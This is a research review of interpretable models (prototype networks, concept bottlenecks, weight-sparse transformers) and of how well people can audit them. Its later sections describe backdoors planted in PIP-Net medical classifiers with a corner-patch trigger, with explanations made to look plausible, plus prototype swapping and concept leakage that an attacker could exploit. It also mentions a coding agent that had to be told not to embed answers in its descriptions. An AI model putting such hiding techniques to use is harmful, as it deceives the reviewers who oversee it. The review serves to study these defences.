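Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People did well on the valid specifications but were usually wrong about those that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants found one winning plan and stopped looking. A security reviewer who did the same would approve a system because it can behave safely, without checking whether it can also behave dangerously.

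Unfamiliar symbols don't seem to explain the errors. It made no significant difference whether a problem used formulas, indented English or a decision tree, although people tended to prefer the English. The complexity of the specifications made no significant difference either, but they were all short, with at most 49 symbols.

People who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score a little higher, but the 13 who rated themselves familiar were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues point out that such experts seldom check specifications by hand, and think that training in auditing, where people practise finding ways to break rules, might help more. In an earlier study they describe, students on a formal specification course recognised 89% of symbols but correctly interpreted only 63% of incomplete operations, which suggests that learning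 to read the notation is easier than learning to reason with it.

Researchers had rarely tested the claim that such specifications are readable. Siu and colleagues found 25 relevant papers from 2012 to 2022 containing this claim, and in all of them only the authors had interpreted the results.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

For image classifiers, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 people each. They compared four methods on photographs of birds, which most people can't identify unaided:

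- GradCAM makes a heat map after training to show which parts of the image mattered.
- BagNet is interpretable by design. It collects evidence from small regions of the image and adds it up, so its heat map is part of the decision.
- ProtoPNet is a prototype network, which compares regions of the image with stored parts of training photographs.
- ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree.

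In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the correct species. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to use the explanations.

| Method | Correct predictions people believed | Wrong predictions people believed | Correct species chosen from four, when the model was right |
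|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions with every method. If an explanation helps people tell right from wrong, they should believe correct predictions much more often than wrong ones, but the two rates differ by only 3 to 20 percentage points. Suppose a classifier is right about 900 of 1,000 photographs, and a reviewer performs like the participants who saw ProtoPNet. The reviewer would reject about 288 predictions, 241 of them correct, and accept 54 of the 100 wrong ones. The error rate among accepted predictions would fall only from 10% to 7.5%.

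Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust predictions, even wrong ones. The figures are consistent with this, but they don't measure how much of the trust came from the explanations, because no group judged predictions without an explanation. The researchers left this group out because, with the species names hidden, its members would have had no information to use.

The task with four species reduces the effect of a general tendency to say yes. People did better than chance on all four methods when the model was right. When the model was wrong, people using GradCAM found the correct species only 26.4% of the time, and people using BagNet 32.0%. Guessing would give 25%. Nobody tested the prototype methods on wrong predictions in this task.

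Being interpretable by design gave no clear advantage. BagNet predicts the species with the most evidence, so the strongest heat map always shows its prediction. People could see everything they needed to apply this rule by eye, but they identified the prediction only 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong.

ProtoTree had a different problem. Its structure was readable, but its measure of similarity didn't match people's. People answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so they understood how trees work. But their judgements of whether two image parts looked alike had almost no relation to the model's similarity scores (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement). This is another form of Wentworth's complaint about labels.

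*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of these studies. It argues that people give unreliable answers when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and that the studies hid the models' activation values and sorted the prototypes by class, which many of the models don't do. These are reasonable objections to using the figures to rank prototype methods, but they matter less for the finding about trust, which also appeared with heat maps.

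Participants rated their own understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after learning their scores. They said they would give up explanations only for a more accurate model, by an average of 6.2% in low-risk settings and 10.9% in high-risk ones. They therefore valued explanations more when mistakes would be more serious, even though the explanations had done little to help them find mistakes.

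### How many concepts people can use

Concept-based explanations avoid the problem of unclear similarity by naming each part of the decision, but people still have to recognise the concepts. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports a study of 125 people who saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed" for a bedroom. They marked the concepts they could see, and a formula turned their marks into scores for four types of scene. The participants then guessed which type the network had chosen. Another group saw ten example images of each type instead of concepts.

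| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts present that people recognised | Network's choice predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

The concept percentages in the last column show how often the scene with the highest score, based on the concepts people marked, matched the network's choice. The researchers used only photographs for which correct marks would give the network's choice, so perfect recognition would have produced 100%. The shortfall of about a third is entirely due to mistakes in recognising concepts.

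The concepts improved people's predictions by less than five percentage points compared with example images, and they took longer to use. Each group had only about 30 people, and individuals differed widely, so the gain could be due to chance.

Most people didn't want long lists either. When shown explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts and the accuracy of each, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend fewer than 32. A standard concept bottleneck model for birds uses 112, and the language model Steerling-8B has about 33,000 that people can supervise. But the recommended limit is based partly on the preferences of members of the public, and the researchers acknowledge that a developer looking for faults might accept a longer list for greater accuracy.

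### Whether larger models become easier to read

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people could interpret individual units, the basic parts of a vision model. Units were no easier to interpret in larger models or in models trained on more data, and neither the architecture nor the training method helped. The paper concludes that models have to be deliberately designed to be interpretable.

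The experiments assumed that each feature belongs to one unit. If superposition spreads features over many units, a larger network could represent them more clearly while its individual units still looked confusing. So the result is strong evidence against reading large vision models one unit at a time, but little evidence about methods that look for directions across units. The result also dates from 2023, and the researchers had to leave out the largest vision model of the time because its weights weren't public.

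### Language models as readers

Experiments with people are slow, and the readers of a model may increasingly be AI systems. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced human participants with a language model, GPT-4o. They fitted a model to artificial data, gave GPT-4o a printed description of the model and asked questions about it. The 200 questions covered which inputs matter, what the model predicts for a given input, how changing an input affects the output, and which input would produce a given output. The score is the share of questions GPT-4o answered correctly.

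A coding agent then repeatedly rewrote the models, looking for versions that were both accurate and readable by this measure. The researchers used 43 of the questions during the search and kept 157 for a final test. On that test, ordinary linear regression scored 0.69, while TabPFN, a neural network and the most accurate of the standard models, scored 0.17. One of the new models scored 0.71 and was nearly as accurate as TabPFN, with an average rank of 0.19 against 0.16 on a scale where 0 is best. This supports Rudin's view that readable models can be accurate on tables of data, at least if the reader is a language model.

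The score depends on the printed description as well as the model, because a reader can't answer questions if the description leaves out the necessary information. Such omissions are hard to avoid with a large neural network. The score also depends on the reader. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer language model might answer more questions about the same models. Barbiero and colleagues' definition allows for this because it treats a model as interpretable to a particular user. For the same reason, a high score from GPT-4o doesn't show that a person could answer the questions.

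Singh and colleagues had to tell the coding agent not to write the answers into the descriptions. The unseen questions are a sensible check on this, but they don't fully test whether a description is faithful to the fitted model. Some of the correct answers come from the function that generated the artificial data, not from the fitted model's predictions, so a description that contained this function could earn points even if the model computed something else.

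The new models also improved AI agents' performance on a benchmark of complete data analyses by 8% to 73% over standard tools. GPT-4o graded these analyses too, by comparing them with human experts' analyses, so part of the gain may come from using the same language model to design the tools and judge the results.

### Small models, lay readers and no attacker

Most participants were members of the public who had little time. Kim and colleagues' studies took between 7 and 14 minutes on average, and the typical participant had heard of machine learning but knew little about it. A trained analyst with a week to study one model would probably do better. It is unclear how much better, and the 13 experts in Siu and colleagues' study were overconfident, which is a reason not to assume a large improvement.

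The tasks were also easier than real ones in some respects. ProtoTree can take up to ten steps to reach a decision, which overwhelmed people in early trials, so Kim and colleagues had participants make only the last two. The study of concepts used only photographs for which the explanation would agree with the network if people marked the concepts correctly. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of long lists, but it excluded every case in which the explanation was wrong about the network, and an attacker would look for those cases.

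The researchers in these experiments did not choose cases by studying how participants made mistakes. The three-bathroom apartment comes closest, but the researchers designed it around a weakness in the model, not in its readers. An attacker could exploit both. For example, an attacker who knew that people stop checking a specification once they find a winning plan could write one with an obvious winning plan and a well-hidden losing one. Faults would also be much rarer in practice than in Siu and colleagues' experiment, where half of the specifications were invalid. Reviewers who rarely see a fault may be even more inclined to approve what they are shown.

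## Image classifiers built from prototypes and concepts

Prototype networks and concept bottleneck models are the two best-known kinds of deep network designed for people to read. Both end in a weighted sum that people can check by hand. The decision depends just as much on the numbers that go into that sum, which people can't check that way because an ordinary neural network calculates them.

### How a prototype network classifies a bird

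Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet and trained it on CUB, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives an example of its explanations: a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like the stored head and wing bars of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network reaches an answer in five steps:

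1. Its feature layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of a few hundred numbers describing roughly one region of the photograph.
2. It measures the distance d between each cell and each prototype. There are ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all, and each is a list of numbers copied from one cell of a training photograph.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero:

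similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
5. For each species, it multiplies the 2,000 remaining scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total wins.

A photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If ε is small enough to ignore, these scores mean squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Training starts with a weight of 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. If there were only these two prototypes, the clay-coloured sparrow would get 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 points and the Brewer's sparrow 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53. A later stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on what a bird doesn't resemble.

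ProtoPNet loses little accuracy compared with ordinary image networks. Chen and colleagues built it on six such networks and compared each version with the original. Two were more accurate and four were less accurate, by at most 3.5 percentage points. Adding the totals of three ProtoPNets raised the accuracy on cropped photographs to 84.8%, about as good as some of the best networks of the time, but a reader then has 6,000 prototypes to consider.

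The comparisons are part of the decision, which Chen and colleagues claim as the main advantage over post-hoc explanations. They did not measure how interpretable the network was, as Wickramanayake and colleagues pointed out.

### How a concept bottleneck model classifies a bird

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the decision into two functions:

decision = f(g(x))

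The function g turns the photograph x into predictions of named concepts, and f turns those predictions into a species. On CUB, g predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and f computes a weighted sum of these predictions for each species.

A made-up model for telling clay-coloured sparrows from Brewer's sparrows might use two concepts, each scored from 0 to 1:

score = 3 × stripe on crown + 1 × buff breast

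The model predicts "clay-coloured" if the score is 2 or more. Suppose a shadow falls across the bird's head, and g outputs 0.2 for the stripe and 0.8 for the breast. The score is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the model predicts "Brewer's". A birdwatcher who can see the stripe, even without recognising the species, can change the 0.2 to 1, which raises the score to 3.8 and changes the prediction to "clay-coloured".

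Koh and colleagues trained the two functions in three ways, and the choice affected accuracy.

| Training | What f learns from | Species errors on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The true concepts | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Predictions from a finished g | 24.3% |
| Joint | Predictions from g while g is still learning | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% |

Koh and colleagues also tested corrections on knee X-rays, where the model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts such as bone spurs. To simulate a doctor's corrections, they replaced the model's concept predictions with the labels in the data set. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But corrections made one model slightly worse. They had trained it to predict the concepts and the grade together, with very little weight on the concepts. If its concept scores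 had measured only the named concepts, replacing them with the true values should have helped.

### Similarity inside the network and to the eye

A prototype explanation makes sense only if image parts that are close together inside the network look alike to people, and vice versa. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested both directions on ProtoPNets trained on CUB and found exceptions to each.

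In the first experiment, the researchers added noise to photographs that was too faint for people to notice. In one photograph, a prototype showing a bird's head matched the bird's head before the noise was added and its stomach afterwards, with an even higher score. The network still named the right species, so only the explanation had changed. The researchers tried this on two ProtoPNets, using 200 photographs and the five best-matching prototypes in each. They succeeded with at least one prototype in 99.5% of the photographs for one network and 93.0% for the other.

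In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression instead of specially designed noise. They heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 unchanged. This could happen by accident if the photographs came from different sources. The three networks they trained were 80–82% accurate when the test photographs of the same 100 species were compressed, but only 45–50% accurate on the original test photographs.

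Compression leaves faint marks on an image, and in this data set those marks reveal which half of the species a bird belongs to. The networks had evidently learned to use them. But the explanations still showed heads and wings that resembled other heads and wings, so a reader could not tell from them that compression mattered. The X-ray classifier that relied on the word "portable" had the same kind of fault, but here the explanation contains no word for a person to notice.

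Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful, and they think people can easily spot a bad explanation of a bird. They worry more about medical images, where a doctor might hope to learn something new from the patterns a network picks out and so can't tell whether those patterns are sensible.

### Birds recognised by their resemblance to cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, changed the prototypes instead of the photographs. They trained three versions of a more recent, transformer-based prototype network, ProtoViT, on CUB. They then replaced the stored bird parts with parts of car photographs and trained the networks further. They did the same with photographs of 13 bird species that are not in CUB.

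| Version of ProtoViT | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The largest loss was 6.7 percentage points, and the best network lost 1.5. One network identified a Least Auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a car headlight, a similarity the network scored at 3.23 out of 4.

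A likely reason is that a prototype can work as a reference point. Suppose the feature layers place one species at 1 on a line, another at 3, and a car door at 10. The distances to the door are 9 and 7, so the final layer can distinguish the species even though neither looks like a car. The feature layers have already separated the species, which is the difficult part, so almost any varied set of reference points will work. The choice still matters somewhat, since a cruder way of substituting the cars lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points.

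Accuracy and a readable final sum don't show that the resemblance a person sees is the reason for the decision, though an ordinary ProtoViT may still depend on what its prototypes look like. People are also good at finding resemblances after the fact. In the altered network, black wings matched black car doors, and orange feathers matched orange paint. Baniecki and Biecek warn that even these interpretations only approximate what the network learned.

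Nobody who saw the cars would accept this model. The version with unfamiliar birds is more worrying, because its explanations would look normal to anyone who didn't know exactly which species belonged in them.

### Backdoors behind plausible explanations

Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype network, which they trained to classify skin lesions and bone X-rays. They assumed an attacker with full access to the model and its training data. The trigger was a small patch in a corner of the image. In the most successful attack on skin lesion classification, the network's accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 87.6%, but the trigger changed the diagnosis in 97.3% of cases.

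They tried to hide the attack in two ways. In one, the explanation stayed much as it was without the trigger, even though the diagnosis had changed. In the other, the explanation highlighted unrelated parts of the image that seemed to support the new diagnosis. Neither method always worked. With some triggers, or with the trigger in some corners of the image, the network highlighted the patch itself, and a careful reader could have noticed the attack.

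Looking through every prototype in advance would not have revealed the backdoor, because a prototype is shown to people as a set of similar parts of ordinary pictures, and none of those pictures contained the trigger. PIP-Net was also meant to abstain on images unlike its training data, but Baniecki and Biecek's medical networks never abstained when given photographs of birds.

### How a concept score leaks

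Concept bottleneck models give each number a name, which makes them seem safer, but a score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than a yes-or-no answer. Researchers call this extra information leakage.

Suppose that clay-coloured sparrows and chipping sparrows both have wing bars, and that a model has no concept that distinguishes them. The correct wing-bar label is "yes" for both, so f should do no better than guess. But g gives clay-coloured sparrows a score of 0.90 and chipping sparrows 0.98. Both scores round to "yes", so g's wing-bar predictions are 100% accurate. If f predicts "chipping" for scores above 0.94, it classifies every bird correctly by using a difference of 0.08 that has nothing to do with wing bars.

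Joint training rewards this. It minimises

species error + λ × concept error

and Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for birds. With the usual logarithmic measure of error, lowering a correct "yes" from 0.98 to 0.90 raises the concept error by about 0.085, which costs 0.00085 after multiplying by λ. Guessing between two species costs 0.69, and most of that disappears once f can tell them apart. In principle, a single score with 200 distinguishable levels could identify every species in CUB.

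Leakage also explains how an accurate correction can make a right prediction wrong. If a birdwatcher confirms that a clay-coloured sparrow has wing bars by changing the wing-bar value from 0.90 to 1, the model's prediction changes from clay-coloured sparrow to chipping sparrow.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on the knee X-rays. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts at a time and compared each with a model that received that concept's true value. The figures are typical errors on the scale from 0 to 3.

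| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With its best single concept, the joint model did as well as Koh and colleagues' ordinary network, which has no concepts. Predicting from the true value of the same concept gave an error of 0.80. So most of the information the joint model used about the knee was in a score whose name didn't describe that information. The independent models performed about as well as the true concept allows, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only one of the three training methods that works as intended.

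*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) accepts that unwanted information can pass through the bottleneck, and cites three papers as having shown it: one by Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), *Promises and pitfalls of black-box concept learning models* by Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), and one by Makonnen and colleagues (2025).

Independent training doesn't ensure that g uses the right part of the image to predict each concept. Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps to show which pixels each concept prediction depended on. With both independent and joint training, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. They note that the heat-map methods may be at fault, but the labels are also a reason to expect this result. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so if most crows in the data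 have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. A network could therefore identify a crow from its head and predict black wings without using the pixels that show the wings. The model would then be inferring concepts from the species, although it would appear to do the reverse.

### What concept embeddings add

Named concepts often leave out something the task needs, and then an honest bottleneck loses accuracy. Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoid this by giving each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score. Baniecki and Biecek describe the list as a mixture of two embeddings that represent whether the concept is active:

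concept = p × "present" list + (1 − p) × "absent" list

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. The network computes both lists for each image, so they can also encode other information from the image that helps the final prediction. For wing bars, the "present" list might be (1, 0.3) for a clay-coloured sparrow and (1, 0.8) for a chipping sparrow. The first number could represent the wing bars, while the second separates the species by some unlabelled feature, perhaps the tail or the colour of the cap.

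This can recover the lost accuracy for the same reason that leakage improved the one-concept models. If each list had 16 numbers, f would receive 1,792 numbers for the 112 bird concepts. A person can still correct p, which swaps one list for the other, and the answer may well improve. But the correction can't remove the unnamed information, because the other list carries some too. Koh and colleagues had noted a similar difficulty with adding a direct channel from image to answer, since the channel might include the concept that a person is trying to correct.

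### Attempts to repair both designs

The obvious remedy for prototype networks is to train them on the kinds of change that caused trouble. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained two ProtoPNets to withstand small changes to the image, the researchers' success rate at moving a match fell from 99.5% to 34% for one network and from 93% to 27% for the other. Accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. Training against compression sacrificed less accuracy. When each photograph had an even chance of being compressed during training, the networks were 76–78% accurate on original photographs and 75–77% on the altered set, though similarity scores still depended somewhat on compression. This training requires knowing about the compression beforehand.

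*Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the complaint that a species' prototypes often repeat the same thing. Its method groups the features of a large pretrained vision model so that each prototype stands for a different part of the object. The paper also proposes two scores, one for how distinct the parts are and one for how comprehensive they are. Ten prototypes of different parts are easier to understand than ten near-copies of a head, but distinct parts could still serve as landmarks, as the cars did.

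*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) changes the training objective for concept models. An ordinary model has to predict the concept from its internal score, which it can do whether the score is 0.90 or 0.98. The proposed "Minimal" model also has to predict the score from the concept. Since both sparrows have wing bars, it must make the same prediction for both scores, so training pushes them together. A penalty like this discourages leakage but can't guarantee its absence, because training balances it against the reward for naming the right species.

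*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a 2024 design by Vandenhirtz and colleagues that models how concepts vary together. Correcting the wing colour in such a model could also shift its prediction for the tail. This saves a person from making some corrections separately, but a concept's score can still carry information that the concept's name doesn't describe.

Leakage is harder to measure than the one-concept experiment suggests. That experiment works because the true concept alone predicts the grade badly, so any large improvement must come from other information. With all ten concepts, the true values give an error of 0.16 and the joint model does worse, at 0.42, so there is no improvement from which to infer leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues also compared the concepts that mattered to each bird model with those that mattered to a model given the true values. On a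 scale where 1 is perfect agreement, sequential training scored 0.47 and joint training 0.24. This method works with a full set of concepts, but it relies on the same family of heat-map methods that they suspect are unreliable.

### What a security reviewer could rely on

In both designs, a reviewer who has the scores and the weights can recalculate the answer. The reviewer could also see whether someone had tampered with the final weights, for instance by giving one attribute an enormous weight for one species. But the feature layers are as opaque as in any other network, and the backdoors in PIP-Net show that an attacker can exploit these layers without leaving evidence in the explanation.

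Baniecki and Biecek recommend considering concept bottleneck models for secure applications. An attacker can't replace the bird concepts with cars, because labelled examples fix what each concept should mean. A false concept is also easier to notice than a misplaced heat map, since a person can compare "red wing" with the picture. A limited set of concepts also leaves less room for shortcuts. Koh and colleagues found some evidence for this when they pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48–50%.

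That test involved no attacker, however, and Baniecki and Biecek did not attack a concept bottleneck model themselves. They knew of no work on backdoors against such models. Leakage is a reason to doubt their argument as it stands, because a trigger could in principle raise a concept's score from 0.90 to 0.98 and change the predicted species while every concept still appeared correct.

A reviewer can prevent this by rounding every concept to yes or no before f uses it. Any trigger then has to change at least one displayed answer. Rounding is also an easy way to test a finished model. If the predicted species stays the same, the named answers were enough for that photograph. If it changes, the model may have been using leaked information, or rounding may just have removed real uncertainty about a concept, such as a score of 0.55.

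Because f is a weighted sum, the reviewer can also use Barceló and colleagues' method for linear models to work out how many answers would have to change to raise one species' score above another's. An attacker would have to falsify that many answers at once. If one is enough, the reviewer has little protection, because the models' error rate of 3.4% on 112 concepts already means about four wrong answers per photograph, and one more would hardly stand out. People may also fail to notice a false answer, since participants in the earlier study of scene concepts missed many of the concepts present.

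This protection also reduces accuracy. Independent training, the version that leaked least, misclassified 24.0% of bird photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The 24.0% does not include any errors that rounding adds.

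## Language models trained with almost all weights at zero

People can read only the final step of prototype and concept networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) constrained every layer instead. They trained language models with nearly all weights set to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections and people have some hope of tracing them.

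### Training and pruning a sparse model

The models are small transformers that predict Python code. After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with all the weights in use and gradually lower the share they keep, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. At that level, a neuron with 2,000 possible inputs has two input connections on average. The optimiser still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if it becomes large enough.

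This should discourage superposition, because spreading a feature over many neurons takes many connections. (People also call mixture-of-experts models sparse, since these use only part of the network for each token, but almost all of their weights are nonzero.)

To look for circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

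They then prune the model separately for each task. They divide it into nodes, which are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a token's list of numbers. Every node gets an on/off switch, and switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data. A second round of training adjusts only the switches, to reduce both the task error and the number of active nodes. The circuit is the smallest set of nodes they find that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Its edges are the nonzero weights that connect those nodes.

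Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense (ordinary) model with the same overall loss on code. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. But a small circuit can still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues also examined three of the circuits by hand.

### How the model closes a string

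The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. It works in four steps:

1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One, the "quote detector", is positive for both kinds of mark. The other, the "quote type classifier", is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer has to choose which earlier token to copy from. It compares a number from the current token, the query, with a number from each earlier token, the key. Here the query is always positive and the key comes from the quote detector, so the head attends to the opening mark.
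3. The head copies the output of the quote type classifier from the opening mark to the current position.
4. A positive number there raises the score of a double mark, and a negative one raises the score of a single mark.

Gao and colleagues are confident that the model closes strings this way on their task, but only some of the circuit's nodes have a single meaning across the whole training data. The circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The explanation therefore covers only one behaviour of these components.

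### Counting brackets

In the bracket task, the model has to close a flat list with one bracket or a nested list with two. The circuit first detects every opening bracket. An attention head then averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, which serves as a measure of nesting depth. A second attention head applies a threshold to this average, and the model outputs two closing brackets only if the average exceeds it.

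This is an odd way to count, because an average depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list has 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the model closes it with only one bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the flat list would raise the average to about 0.18 (two brackets in 11 tokens), and the model would close the list with two brackets instead of one.

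Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of failure from the circuit and produced both in the model. The failure on long lists also appeared in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models count brackets in a similar way. Nanda and colleagues had suggested testing an explanation by using it to craft inputs that fool the model, and this explanation passes that test. An attacker could likewise study a readable model to find inputs that fool an unreadable one.

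Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits because they looked simple, and each took roughly a researcher-day to read. Even so, they were less sure of the later ones. They are "reasonably confident" about the bracket circuit, but only "believe" they know how the model tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without first knowing the task, but they think people might find the string circuit by following its edges. The string circuit is therefore more encouraging for security, because a hidden behaviour is a task nobody has thought to write down.

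### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

Pruning searches a very large number of possible subnetworks for one that can do the task, and might find one that the full model doesn't use. This weakness affects all 20 tasks. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models mostly had smaller circuits than a dense one, though on one of three tasks the advantage was slight and one sparse model had no advantage.

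Drori then pruned a model to do a nonsense task: predict "is" after "when leo went to the woods," and "when" after the same phrase about Rita. A circuit of about 30 nodes was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she" correctly. Training would not have taught the model this nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled the behaviour from parts that do something else.

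Another experiment used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. The two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time on sentences where both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut. But in many of the 77 successful pruning runs, the circuit used the shortcut and gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences. Even a complete understanding of such a circuit would therefore have led to a wrong conclusion about how the full model chooses pronouns.

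Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero. This gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their average, but Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the circuit for "he" or "she" had around 100 nodes. Drori regards the results as evidence against the pruning method, not against training sparse models. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that freezing nodes at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness. A commenter on Drori's post proposed letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate, and accepting the circuit only if it works in the worst case.

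The bracket circuit has stronger evidence behind it than most, because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model. The 16-fold figure is weaker evidence for the tasks that nobody examined by hand, since a circuit can be small and accurate without reflecting how the full model does the task.

### Describing weights one at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe when single nonzero weights matter, without choosing tasks. For each weight, they set it to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python functions to describe those places. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

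To score a description, they switch the weight on only where the description applies and see how much of the damage this repairs:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

The inverse score uses the same formula, but with the weight on everywhere except where the description applies. A good description has high recovery and a low inverse score. Suppose the original loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If switching the weight on at "import" and "from" lowers the loss to 2.002, the recovery is 0.8. If switching it on everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.008, the inverse score is 0.2.

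A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75 and the inverse is at most 0.25. The description can apply to at most half of the text, because one that applied everywhere would get perfect scores without explaining anything. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then repeated the test on ten new samples of text and counted a weight as robustly described only if its average score was reliably high enough.

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on one new sample | Robustly described |
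|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (code) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they share a design and training data, and sparsity increased the robust share about sixfold between them. Pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points across the four language models used to write the descriptions. Stronger description writers produced higher pass rates, but the sparse models always had the advantage.

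The descriptions also break down what a neuron detects, even when that already seemed clear. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model fires on numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. The label "detects digits" would be correct but would leave out this distinction.

Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no robust description. A hidden mechanism can only consist of nonzero weights, so counting the zeros, which make up about 99% of that model's weights, would raise the explained share to more than 99% without helping to rule out such a mechanism. If describing a weight counted as searching it, describing 15% of the nonzero weights would reduce a 10% chance of a hidden mechanism to 8.6%.

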